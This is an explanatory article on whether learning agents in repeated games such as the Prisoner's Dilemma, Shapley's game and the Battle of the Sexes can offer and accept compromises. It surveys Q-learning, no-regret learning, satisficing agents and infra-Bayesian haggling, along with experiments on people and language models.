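# Can learning agents be trained to accept profitable compromises as well as offer them?

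## What does it mean to offer or to accept a compromise?

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, so what one of them does now can affect how the others act later. Many repeated games allow a compromise, a joint pattern of play that gives every player more than it can guarantee itself alone, though less than its best conceivable payoff. One player has to offer the compromise, either in words or through actions that make it worth the other's while to go along. The other has to accept it by recognising that the proposed pattern benefits it and then playing its part. Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, wanted both abilities in one learning agent, a program that adjusts its play based on the payoffs it receives. They called the players it meets its associates, a term that covers both people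 and programs, whether friendly or not.

An agent can fail to accept a compromise even when it can correctly predict the proposed pattern. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found a clear example with GPT-4, then OpenAI's largest language model. In the game they used, the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose one of two options. They earn something only if they choose the same one, and each player earns more from a different option. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between the options, starting with the one that paid GPT-4 more. People who play this game repeatedly tend to settle into the same alternation. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that paid it more, so both players earned nothing in about every second round. If it had followed the alternation, it would have earned its smaller payoff in those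 rounds and the same amount as before in the others.

The team then checked whether the pattern was too hard for the model. When they asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, its predictions followed the alternation from round 5 onward. When they presented the same history as a game between two outsiders, its predictions did so by round 3. When they had it predict first and then choose, it began to alternate itself from round 6. Changing the labels, the order of the options and the payoffs did not remove the original failure. However, the model had little room to reason, since it had to answer with a single token, roughly one short word.

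Later models did better at this game, though unevenly. *FAIRGAME* (2025), a framework for testing language-model agents with game theory, includes a repeated Battle of the Sexes with four of them, all of which now have successors. It reports near-perfect coordination by the end for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moderate coordination for GPT-4o, moderate misalignment for Mistral Large and very little coordination for Llama 3.1 405B. Coordination here means only that both players picked matching options, so the results don't show whether the players took turns or one gave way every time.

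### What one player can secure and what two can reach

Most research on learning to compromise uses matrix games. In each round, every player picks an action from a short list, everyone sees the choices, and a table determines the payoffs. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table below shows the version Crandall and Goodrich used in 2005, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

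| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the strategy that earns it the most given what it believes the others are doing. Here defection is always the best response, because it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each is playing a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium in a single round of this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so, are called social dilemmas.

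The maximin value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. To find it, take each strategy in turn, work out the worst the others could do to it, and keep the strategy whose worst case is best:

maximin value = max (over own strategies) of min (over the others' actions) of own expected payoff

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator may get 0 but a defector always gets at least 1, so the maximin value is 1. The 2005 paper calls this the minimax value. In some games the maximin strategy is to randomise. A player of Rock, Paper, Scissors who picks each action a third of the time cannot lose on average, while any fixed choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it.

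Selfish players can sustain more outcomes when a game is repeated. Suppose both players cooperate, and each would answer a single defection by defecting forever. Suppose also that a payoff one round later counts γ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever is then worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when γ is 1/2 or more, so for players who care enough about the future, cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game, though not of a single round.

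The folk theorem gives a general condition under which some equilibrium of the repeated game yields a given pair of average payoffs. The players must be able to produce the pair by mixing the outcomes in the table over time, and it must give each player at least its maximin value, which is 1. The players must also expect play to continue with high enough probability. Always cooperating, which yields (3, 3), meets the condition on payoffs, and so does swapping the roles of exploiter and victim every round, which yields (2.5, 2.5). The column player can also always cooperate while the row player defects every second round, which averages (4, 1.5). Even permanent mutual defection qualifies. The theorem therefore shows that compromises are available to self-interested players, but it does not determine which one they should choose, and two players may reasonably want different ones.

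To have a fixed point of comparison, Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, turned to the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their fallback payoffs, here their maximin values:

maximise (u₁ − m₁) × (u₂ − m₂) over all reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) in which neither player falls below its fallback

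where u is a player's average payoff and m its maximin value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation gives (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. Swapping roles gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the lopsided (4, 1.5) gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so mutual cooperation wins. The solution is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off, and it meets Nash's definition of fairness. Crandall and Goodrich did not treat it as the outcome every agent must aim for. A self-interested agent can sometimes get an associate to settle for less than its bargaining share, and in their view it has no reason to refuse.

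When both payoff tables are known, a good equilibrium of a two-player repeated game can be found efficiently with the algorithm Littman and Stone gave in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2005), which builds on the folk theorem. For three players, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that finding even an approximate equilibrium is intractable, unless a whole class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy. Halpern, Pass and Seeman replied in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) that an efficient method exists if the players are themselves programs with limited computing time and a memory, and if public-key encryption is possible. None of these results shows how an agent could reach such an equilibrium by playing. Crandall and Goodrich remarked in 2005 that nobody knew how to learn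 the equilibrium that Littman and Stone could compute.

The usual starting point for learning by playing is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, its running estimate of all the discounted payoff that will follow if it takes a in s. In a repeated matrix game the situation is usually just what everyone did in the last round. After each round the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

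new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.95, the old estimate is 40, the payoff is 3 and the best estimate in the next situation is 50. The new estimate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.95 × 50) = 41.05. With γ at 0.95, the value in Crandall and Goodrich's experiments, a payoff ten rounds away counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally tries others. The method provably finds the right values if the agent tries every action in every situation often enough, α shrinks at a suitable pace, and the agent's surroundings do not change. The last condition does not hold when the agent's associate is also learning, because the associate's behaviour can change.

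### Offers made by actions alone

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can compromise by repeating the same move every round. Other compromises require players to take turns losing, which is harder to start without talking. Shapley's game, in which each player has three actions, is a small example. The table shows the winner for each pair of actions. A win is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0.

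| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | nobody | column player | row player |
| **Row plays b** | row player | nobody | column player |
| **Row plays c** | column player | row player | nobody |

In three cells of the payoff matrix only the row player receives 1, in three only the column player receives 1, and in the other three neither receives anything. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose at random. Each then averages 1/3, which is also the maximin value. If they take turns winning, each averages 1/2.

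One way to take turns is for the row player to stay on a while the column player switches between b and c. The column player could win every round against a by staying on b, so it offers a compromise when it moves to c and lets the row player win. The row player accepts by staying on a, even though it could win again by switching to c in any round when the column player is due to return to b.

A row player that misses the offer does badly. Suppose it always plays the best response to the column player's previous move. After b it plays c, but the column player also moves to c, and nobody wins. After c it plays a, but the column player returns to b and wins. The row player therefore never wins a round, and it earns less than it would by choosing at random. The column player still averages 1/2, so it cannot tell from its own payoffs that the offer has failed.

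People make and accept such offers, often quickly. In *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) had 192 students in Hong Kong play a game modelled on two fishermen choosing between a good spot and a bad one. If both went to the same spot, they split its catch. In any single round, a player earned more by going to the good spot, whatever the other player did, but over repeated rounds both earned more by taking turns there than by sharing it every time. Each student played seven matches, each against a different partner, and each match had a one-in-ten chance of ending after every round.

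The experiment had two versions, which differed in how much a player lost by making an offer. In the milder one, a player who yielded the good spot to someone already going there earned 42 instead of 49. In the harsher one, the player earned 20 instead of 60. Taking turns averaged 70 in both. Among matches that lasted more than four rounds, pairs reached steady turn-taking in 40 per cent of cases in the milder version and 19 per cent in the harsher one. Most often, these pairs started at once. One player took the bad spot in the first round, and the other understood the offer and took the bad spot in the second. Pairs reached turn-taking and later stopped in only 9 of 664 matches.

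Whether players had taken turns with earlier partners mattered more than how many points they lost by conceding. When both had done so, every pair took turns again. When neither had, 20 per cent of pairs took turns in the milder version and 7 per cent in the harsher one. With one experienced player the rates were 28 and 24 per cent, so a single player who knew the pattern was usually not enough. This was partly because even experienced players with an inexperienced partner opened with a concession less than half the time in the harsher version. But some players did concede and got nothing in return. One experienced player alternated for 11 rounds while the partner stayed on the good spot, and the partner began to yield only after the other had apparently given up. Cason and colleagues present this pair as an exception, and in their milder version such patience lost a player only 7 points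 for each unreturned concession.

### The two halves of the requirement

The 2005 paper sets two conditions for a successful learner. Under the security property, the agent should never learn a strategy whose average payoff is below its maximin value. The compromise/cooperate property has two parts, called influence and compromise.

Influence concerns the agent's effect on others. The associates count as cooperative at a given moment if the agent has a strategy that would earn it more than its maximin value against what they are playing. Some courses of action up to a time T may leave the associates cooperative from then on, as long as the agent keeps to strategies that profit from it. If any such course exists, an agent with the influence half follows one and afterwards collects the gain. Crandall and Goodrich conceded that meeting this requirement in full would take omniscience, and asked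 only that a learner meet it with a large class of other learners in a large class of games.

The paper describes compromise in a single line: others can influence the agent in any game that is not purely competitive, meaning any game where some outcome gives every player more than its maximin value. The paper's "influence" corresponds to offering a compromise, and its "compromise" to accepting one. Researchers also speak of teaching strategies, which reward and punish an associate until it behaves as the teacher wants, and following strategies, which adapt to the associate's behavior and so can be taught.

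The second half of the property does not specify how many rounds an associate must make concessions before the agent responds, or how good the terms must be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that agrees to always cooperate while its associate defects every second time earns 1.5, which is more than its maximin value, so it counts as having compromised. An agent that holds out for mutual cooperation and gets it also counts. The property does not address whether it is right to accept the lopsided terms, which depends on what else the associate could be brought to accept.

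To do well together, two copies of an agent must each be able to influence the other and be influenced by it. If they can only influence, each waits for the other to give way, and if they can only be influenced, neither proposes anything. Self-play, in which an algorithm meets copies of itself, is therefore a natural first test, and Crandall and Goodrich used it. Of eight typical learning algorithms they listed in 2005, none had both security and the compromise/cooperate property, even in self-play. Their own algorithm, M-Qubed, provably had security and showed the compromise/cooperate property with copies of itself in many games, but not with many other kinds of learner. Success in self-play is weak evidence that an agent can accept terms from an unfamiliar agent, because copies share habits and an agent may find it easy to accept terms it would have proposed itself.

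### Putting a number on compromise

In 2011 Crandall and Goodrich replaced the yes-or-no property with a score, the level of compromise. It compares an agent's long-run average payoff with its maximin value and with its payoff under the Nash bargaining solution:

level of compromise = (average payoff − maximin value + 1) / (bargaining payoff − maximin value + 1)

They first rescale the payoffs of every game so that each player's worst is 0 and best is 1. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means dividing by 5. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. The maximin value is 0.2 and the bargaining payoff is 0.6, so the denominator is 1.4.

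| Long-run pattern | Agent's average payoff | Level of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Associate exploits the agent every round | 0 | 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71 |
| They swap the roles of exploiter and victim | 0.5 | 1.3/1.4 ≈ 0.93 |
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 1 |
| Agent exploits the associate every round | 1 | 1.8/1.4 ≈ 1.29 |

The added 1s keep the fraction usable in purely competitive games, where the bargaining payoff equals the maximin value and the ratio would otherwise be zero divided by zero. They also compress the scale. Two agents that never get beyond mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma have found no compromise, but they still score 0.71. In Shapley's game, agents that play randomly and earn 1/3 each have also found no compromise, and they score 1/(1/2 − 1/3 + 1), or about 0.86. A score of 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to an average payoff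 of 0.46, roughly two-thirds of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore reflect large differences in play.

Crandall and Goodrich used the score to define cooperation. An agent cooperates, in their sense, if it scores 1, or very nearly 1, in every game of conflicting interest against every associate in a stated set. A claim that an agent compromises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the associates, since the set might contain only copies of the agent. The time an agent takes to reach a compromise also matters. In their self-play tests in ten selected games, two copies of an algorithm played 300,000 rounds and were scored on the last 10,000, whereas the pairs of students who managed to take turns needed a median of three rounds.

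The score also cannot distinguish offering from accepting, because it depends only on what the agent earned. An agent that never concedes scores 1.29 when paired with an associate that always gives in, well above an agent that accepts mutual cooperation. To learn whether an agent can accept a compromise, an experimenter has to pair it with an associate that insists on reasonable terms and see whether the agent eventually accepts them.

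### One move that could mean three things

Unlike the agents described so far, the agent in the 2011 paper cannot look up what a compromise is worth to the other side, because it sees everybody's actions but only its own payoffs. Crandall and Goodrich illustrated the difficulty with a row player who chooses between a and b and knows only the first column of payoffs in this table. The other three columns give the column player's payoffs in three different games, any of which the row player might be playing.

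| Row's and column's actions | Row player's payoff | Column player's, competitive game | Column player's, common-interest game | Column player's, conflicting-interest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a, d | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| b, c | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| b, d | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the column player chooses d, the row player should choose a in both games and get 1.0. In the competitive game, d is a mistake or an experiment, because c would have given the column player a higher reward whatever the row player did, and the row player should take the 1.0 for as long as the column player keeps choosing d. In the common-interest game, d is the column player's best action, and both players get 1.0.

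The conflicting-interest game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The column player loses 0.4 a round by choosing d while the row player stays on a, so d makes sense only as a proposal to move from (a, c), which gives the row player 0.3 and the column player 0.4, to (b, d), which gives them 0.7 and 0.6. To accept, the row player has to choose b and get 0.7 instead of the 1.0 it would get from a. The row player has seen nothing so far that distinguishes this game from the other two, and a learner that follows its own payoffs will choose a in all three.

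The row player could try to find out which game it is playing. If it stays on a, an associate with common interests will keep choosing d, while in the other two games an associate that looks after its own payoff will eventually return to c. To tell those two games apart, the row player has to choose b for a while. Each time the associate responds with c, the row player earns nothing, when a would have secured 0.3. Even if the associate keeps choosing c, the row player can't be sure which of the two games it is playing, because in the conflicting-interest game, too, the associate earns its highest payoff by choosing c for as long as the row player keeps choosing b.

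## Why do learners miss compromises that would pay them, and does settling for "good enough" help?

An agent that sees only its own payoffs may be unable to tell whether its associate is offering a compromise or making a mistake. For most learning algorithms, though, better information would not be enough to fix the problem. A learner can know every payoff in the table, predict its associate accurately and still reject a profitable offer because of how it estimates the value of its own actions.

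### Good estimates of the wrong quantity

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning methods, an agent counts how often its associate has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as a fixed strategy and plays the best response to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the associate has cooperated in a share p of the rounds, the agent expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from defecting. Defecting therefore looks better by 1 + p, and when the associate offers a compromise by cooperating, p rises and defecting looks better still. If the associate has cooperated in 90 of 100 rounds, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

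The calculation leaves out how the associate will react. Suppose the associate plays tit-for-tat, meaning it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 1 in every round but the first, while one that always cooperates earns 3 in every round. But once the agent defects, the associate defects too, so the agent counts mostly defections by the associate. The counts are accurate, but they only record how the associate responds to defection, so the agent never finds out how the associate would respond to steady cooperation.

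Q-learning can in principle learn the reactions of an associate that does not change, but when two Q-learners start together, both change. In a simplified case, with a discount factor of 0 and the last round's moves ignored, each estimate is just a running average of payoffs. While both learners still choose at random, cooperating pays 1.5 on average and defecting pays 3. Both therefore drift towards defection, and defecting soon pays only 1. That is less than the 1.5 each still estimates for cooperating, so one of them tries cooperating again. If the other is still defecting, the first earns 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for cooperating falls to 1.35, 1.22, 1.09 and then 0.98, and it goes back to defecting. If both had returned to cooperation in the same rounds, they would have earned 3 each and might have kept cooperating.

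Learners can miss a profitable compromise even when nobody can gain by defecting. *Towards a Pareto-optimal Solution in General-Sum Games* (Sen, Airiau and Mukherjee, 2003) tested learners on a symmetric game with three actions per player. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
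| **Row plays 3** | 9 | 15 | 5 |

If both learners play action 1, each gets 10 and neither can do better by switching. The learners estimated the payoff of every pair of actions and weighted those estimates by how often the associate had played each action. They experimented a lot at first and less over time. In most runs, both ended up playing action 3 and got 5 each. Against an associate still choosing at random, action 1 averages 3.3 and action 3 averages 9.7, so both learners move to action 3 early. After that, a learner has reason to return to action 1 only if it believes its associate, when choosing between 1 and 3, picks 1 more than five-sixths of the time.

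The result changed when one agent could truthfully reveal its move before the other chose. The second agent then learned to respond to action 1 with action 1, and the pair reached the outcome worth 10 each. In another of the games Sen and colleagues tried, action 3 was the better choice whatever the other player did. Revealing moves made no difference there, and most pairs stayed at 5 each although 10 each was available.

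Exploration adds to the difficulty because a learner has to keep trying actions it currently thinks are worse, and its associate cannot tell an experimental defection from a deliberate one. Suppose a learner has settled on cooperation but picks an action at random in one round out of ten. Half of those picks are defections, so it defects about once every 20 rounds. If its associate answers any defection by defecting forever, the chance that they are still cooperating after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Tit-for-tat punishes for only one round, but when both players use it, one stray defection leaves them taking turns exploiting each other, which lowers their average payoff from 3 to 2.5 a round.

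### Learning without regret

A different family of algorithms aims at having no regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned by playing one action throughout:

regret = payoff of the best single action against the associate's actual moves − payoff the agent received

An algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero or below as play continues. An agent that kept missing a profitable compromise might seem bound to build up a large regret. It doesn't, because the formula holds the associate's moves fixed. Here are two agents that each play 100 rounds with tit-for-tat:

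| Agent's play | Payoff received | Best single action against the same moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | Defect, for 500 | 200 |
| Always defects | 104 | Defect, for 104 | 0 |

The agent that earned 104 has no regret, while the one that earned 300 has a lot. No agent could have earned the 500, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

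In the Prisoner's Dilemma this holds with every associate. Defecting always pays at least 1 more than cooperating, so each round in which the agent cooperates adds at least 1 to its regret for not always defecting. Its average regret can fall to zero only if the share of rounds in which it cooperates does too. A no-regret learner therefore cannot settle into mutual cooperation, whatever the associate offers and however often. When two copies of GIGA-WoLF, a no-regret algorithm, play this game, both soon defect and earn 1 each. Researchers have designed algorithms to avoid this problem while keeping the no-regret guarantee, but they tested the early ones mainly with fixed associates such as tit-for-tat, and hardly at all with other learners.

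### A dilemma for any number of players

To see how such learners behave in larger groups and with more than two choices, Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the Prisoner's Dilemma to what they called the multi-agent social dilemma. In each round, each of N agents divides M units of a resource between a selfish goal and a goal that the whole group shares. An agent's payoff is:

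payoff = (average contribution to the group goal − k × own contribution) / (M × (1 − k))

Before the division, each contributed unit gives every agent 1/N and lowers the contributor's payoff by k. The game requires k to be above 1/N, so that contributing always leaves the contributor worse off, and below 1, so that the group always gains. The division scales the payoffs so that each agent gets 1 if everyone contributes everything and 0 if nobody contributes. Keeping everything is an agent's best response to anything the others do, and everyone doing so is the only equilibrium of a single round. If the agents fall back to that equilibrium when they fail to agree, the Nash bargaining solution is for everyone to contribute everything.

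*Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, a companion manuscript by Stimpson and Goodrich, works through a case with three agents, each with two units, and k = 0.5. The table shows one agent's payoff for some of the possible contributions.

| Own contribution | Others give 0 in total | Others give 2 in total | Others give 4 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
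| 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Each unit an agent contributes lowers its own payoff by 1/6 and raises each of the other two agents' payoffs by 1/3. This allows intermediate compromises. If everyone contributes one unit, each gets 0.5, which is better than nothing but only half of what they could have.

Belief-based learners do badly in this game because their beliefs about the others do not change how likely they are to choose each action. These relatives of fictitious play estimate what the others will do, compute the expected payoff of every action and choose the better ones more often. But the others' contributions add the same amount to the payoff of every action, so they cancel out when the learner compares its options. Keeping a unit is worth 1/6 more than contributing it whether the other two agents give nothing or everything, so even a perfect model of them would not change the learner's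 behaviour. With five agents, three units each and k = 0.6, learners that ignored payoffs would average 0.5. Those moderately sensitive to payoffs would average 0.36, and highly sensitive ones 0.012. The simulations agreed with these predictions. The cancellation depends on the payoffs being linear. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gap between the two actions' expected payoffs, 1 + p, varies with the agent's beliefs but never changes sign.

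Stimpson and Goodrich also tested Q-learners, because Sandholm and Crites had found in 1995 that Q-learners sometimes reach efficient outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They ran 200 trials with each group size (two, three and ten agents), giving every agent two choices and up to 10,000 rounds to learn. The agents always settled, usually on the selfish equilibrium and occasionally on mutual cooperation. Changing the learning rate, the discount factor or the number of units made little difference. Letting the agents condition their choices on everyone's previous moves made no significant difference either.

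### Settling for good enough

The alternative that Stimpson and Goodrich proposed does without estimates of what actions are worth. Herbert Simon had introduced the word satisficing for choosing something that is good enough, as opposed to the best. An agent of this kind has an aspiration level, the payoff it currently regards as good enough, and does the following in each round:

1. It compares its payoff with its aspiration level.
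2. If the payoff is at least as high, it will repeat its action in the next round. If not, it will pick an action at random.
3. It sets its new aspiration level to λ × old level + (1 − λ) × payoff, where λ is between 0 and 1.

A λ close to 1 makes the aspiration level change slowly. The agent needs to know its own actions and observe its own payoffs, but it does not need to know the rules of the game, what other agents did, or even that there are other agents.

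The table traces two such agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with C for cooperate and D for defect. Both start with an aspiration level of 3.5, and λ is 0.9 to keep the example short.

| Round | Aspirations (row, column) | Actions | Payoffs | Whose aspiration does the payoff meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50, 3.50 | C, C | 3, 3 | Neither |
| 2 | 3.45, 3.45 | D, C | 5, 0 | Row's |
| 3 | 3.61, 3.11 | D, D | 1, 1 | Neither |
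| 4 | 3.34, 2.89 | D, D | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 5 | 3.11, 2.71 | C, D | 0, 5 | Column's |
| 6 | 2.80, 2.93 | D, D | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 7 | 2.62, 2.74 | C, C | 3, 3 | Both |

Both players cooperate in round 1, but stop because their aspirations are still higher than the payoff. In round 2 the row player gets a payoff that meets its aspiration, at the column player's expense. The column player's payoff falls short of its aspiration, so it tries another action, and the row player loses its advantage a round later. From round 8 on, both keep cooperating and their aspirations climb towards 3.

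When both aspirations are between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that meets them both. Mutual defection gives each player too little, and exploitation leaves one player with 0. That player will keep changing its action until the exploitation ends. Aspirations tend to stay in this range for a while because the average payoff when both players choose at random is 2.25.

### Demands that start high and fall slowly

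In self-play, these agents did far better than Q-learners. Stimpson and Goodrich averaged results over 500 games for each setting of the multi-agent social dilemma. Pairs earned close to the maximum when they had few units to divide. Their average payoff fell as the number of units rose towards 20 but stayed fairly high, mainly because pairs that missed full contribution usually settled close to it.

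Larger groups had more trouble. With ten agents and a moderate number of units, the average payoff approached 0.5, which is what agents get by choosing at random. One reason is that when N agents with M units each choose at random, the chance that they all contribute everything in a given round is only 1/(M + 1)ᴺ. This is one in four for two agents with one unit each, but less than one in a million for ten agents with three units each. The ten agents' aspirations will have dropped long before they all happen to contribute everything.

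Slow updating gives agents time to find a good outcome before they become willing to accept a bad one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that starts with an aspiration of 2.6 and is exploited every round gets nothing, so its aspiration falls. Once it reaches 1, the agent is willing to settle for mutual defection. This takes two rounds with λ at 0.5, ten with 0.9 and 96 with 0.99. A low starting aspiration removes this protection. If two agents both start at 0.5 and happen to defect in the first round, each gets 1, which is above its aspiration, so neither ever tries anything else.

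A more patient agent, with λ closer to 1, takes longer to settle down. The time needed is proportional to 1/|log λ|, which is roughly 20 rounds for λ at 0.95, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. This slowness helps with associates who never contribute, because it makes the agent likely to stop contributing too, which is relevant to the question of security.

*Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) calculates how much patience improves agents' chances of ending up at a nearly efficient outcome in a much wider class of games. An outcome is nearly efficient if no other outcome in the table would give every player more than an extra ε. In one round, an aspiration can move by at most (1 − λ) times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with λ at 0.99, this is 0.01 × 5, or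 0.05. With ε at 0.5, the agents' aspirations therefore take at least ten rounds to fall through the range in which only nearly efficient outcomes can satisfy both agents. If the agents have at least a one-in-four chance of reaching such an outcome in each of these rounds, the probability that they miss it every time is at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent.

With ten players and two actions each, there are 1,024 outcomes instead of four. For the same assurance, the agents would need nearly 3,000 rounds within that range, and λ would have to be about 0.99997. Crandall and Goodrich noted that their bound is too pessimistic for many games, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of players.

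The economists who first analysed this kind of learning had found a way to make the starting point matter less. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied two players with two actions each, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in some games of coordination and common interest. A player whose payoff fell short of its aspiration switched actions with a probability that depended on the size of the shortfall. Occasionally, a player's aspiration also shifted up or down at random. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations otherwise change slowly enough and the random shifts are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

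Without trembles, the players may settle on mutual defection and stay there. Suppose they have, each with an aspiration of 1, and a tremble raises one player's aspiration to 1.1. That player tries cooperating and gets 0, while the other player gets 5. With λ at 0.99, the other player's aspiration rises to 1.04. Mutual defection now satisfies neither player, and only mutual cooperation would satisfy both. A tremble can also disrupt mutual cooperation, but both players then start searching with aspirations near 3, so they have a long time to return to mutual cooperation before either would settle for 1.

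Karandikar and colleagues acknowledged that a satisficing player often fails to learn the best response to an associate that never changes. If the associate always cooperates and the player's aspiration is 2.5 when it first cooperates, the player will keep accepting a payoff of 3 and never discover that it could earn 5.

### What can a satisficing agent accept?

A satisficing agent can get the payoff from a compromise without recognizing that its associate has proposed one. Suppose the associate plays tit-for-tat and insists on mutual cooperation. Once the agent's aspiration is between 1 and 3, it only has to cooperate twice in a row by chance to reach this compromise. It may get 0 the first time, but the second time the associate also cooperates and both get 3, so the agent keeps cooperating. It does this without the calculation that misleads fictitious play.

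Satisficing even helps when a row player cannot tell which of three games it is in, because the agents can find the right outcome in two of them without knowing which one they are playing. In the conflicting-interest game, the proposed compromise pays the row player 0.7 and the column player 0.6. If two satisficing agents have lowered their aspirations to 0.65 and 0.55, only the compromise satisfies both. In the common-interest game, if both aspirations are between 0.7 and 1, only the outcome that pays each agent 1 satisfies both.

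An explicit goal of *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) was for such an agent to find nearly efficient outcomes with associates who are inclined to cooperate. However, the agent can only settle into a compromise that consists of repeating one action, so it does badly when the compromise is to take turns. One example is the Battle of the Sexes with an associate that alternates between the two options, the pattern GPT-4 could predict but failed to follow. Once the agent's aspiration has fallen below the smaller of the two payoffs for matching, any match satisfies it, and it repeats its choice just as the associate switches to the other option. It then gets nothing and picks at random, which gives it an even chance of a match in the next round. As a result, it matches its associate in only a third of the rounds. Tossing a coin every round, or sticking to one option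 as GPT-4 did, would produce a match half the time.

Two satisficing agents do only as well as random play in Shapley's game, in which at most one player can win a round. Once their aspirations have fallen below 1, only a win satisfies them. The winner repeats its action and the loser picks one at random, so the next round is equally likely to be won by the same player, the other player or nobody. The same odds apply after a round that nobody won. Each player therefore averages 1/3.

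An agent can also be satisfied too soon. Crandall and Goodrich describe a game in which one agent has an action that pays it fairly well whatever the other does. If its aspiration is low enough when it first tries that action, it will repeat it forever, even if another pair of actions would pay both agents more. It will not respond to any later change in the other agent's behaviour, including a better offer. Agents can also settle too soon when the game itself changes, because the method relies on aspirations that start high. The 2004 paper therefore adds a version with trembles, which lets the agents resume their search from time to time.

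How good a deal the agent accepts depends on whose aspirations drop first. In the multi-agent social dilemma, agents are most likely to reach the Nash bargaining solution when they begin with similar aspirations and update them at similar speeds. In a game with several efficient outcomes, such as the Battle of the Sexes, an agent that lowers its aspirations faster than its associate will often end up permanently with the smaller payoff. Satisficing agents have some influence on each other, since a dissatisfied agent keeps changing its action and so prevents the other from enjoying a one-sided arrangement for long. But they cannot choose when to concede, and they cannot reward an associate for conceding.

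### Haggling over hypotheses

A more recent proposal, infra-Bayesian haggling, lowers demands in a similar way but gives each agent explicit hypotheses about how its associates respond to its actions. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may describe some features of the world and leave others open. The agent judges a plan by the worst outcome the hypothesis allows. In a repeated game, each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and acts on one under which it expects a high payoff. When an associate makes a move that the hypothesis rules out, the agent drops it and tries another. The payoff the agent expects under its current hypothesis is its demand, which serves as its aspiration level.

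In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent starts with the hypothesis that the other will let itself be exploited. Both defect, which refutes both hypotheses, so they move on to less ambitious ones under which they have to cooperate some of the time. If their lists of hypotheses are similar enough, they should end up cooperating in most rounds. If one agent runs out of ambitious hypotheses somewhat sooner, it will probably accept less favourable terms. If it runs out much sooner, mutual defection is the most likely result. Every list includes the hypothesis that the other agent might do anything at all, which no observation can refute. An agent that falls back on this hypothesis defects and guarantees itself a payoff of at least 1.

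Two agents whose demands are compatible still have to begin the same pattern of play together. For this, the proposal relies on "password hypotheses", under which the others will keep to a certain pattern once the agent has played a particular sequence of moves, as long as the agent keeps to its own part. The pattern can be a cycle, so haggling agents could in principle take turns in the Battle of the Sexes, which satisficing agents cannot do. They would need enough such hypotheses in common and would have to enter the cycle in step.

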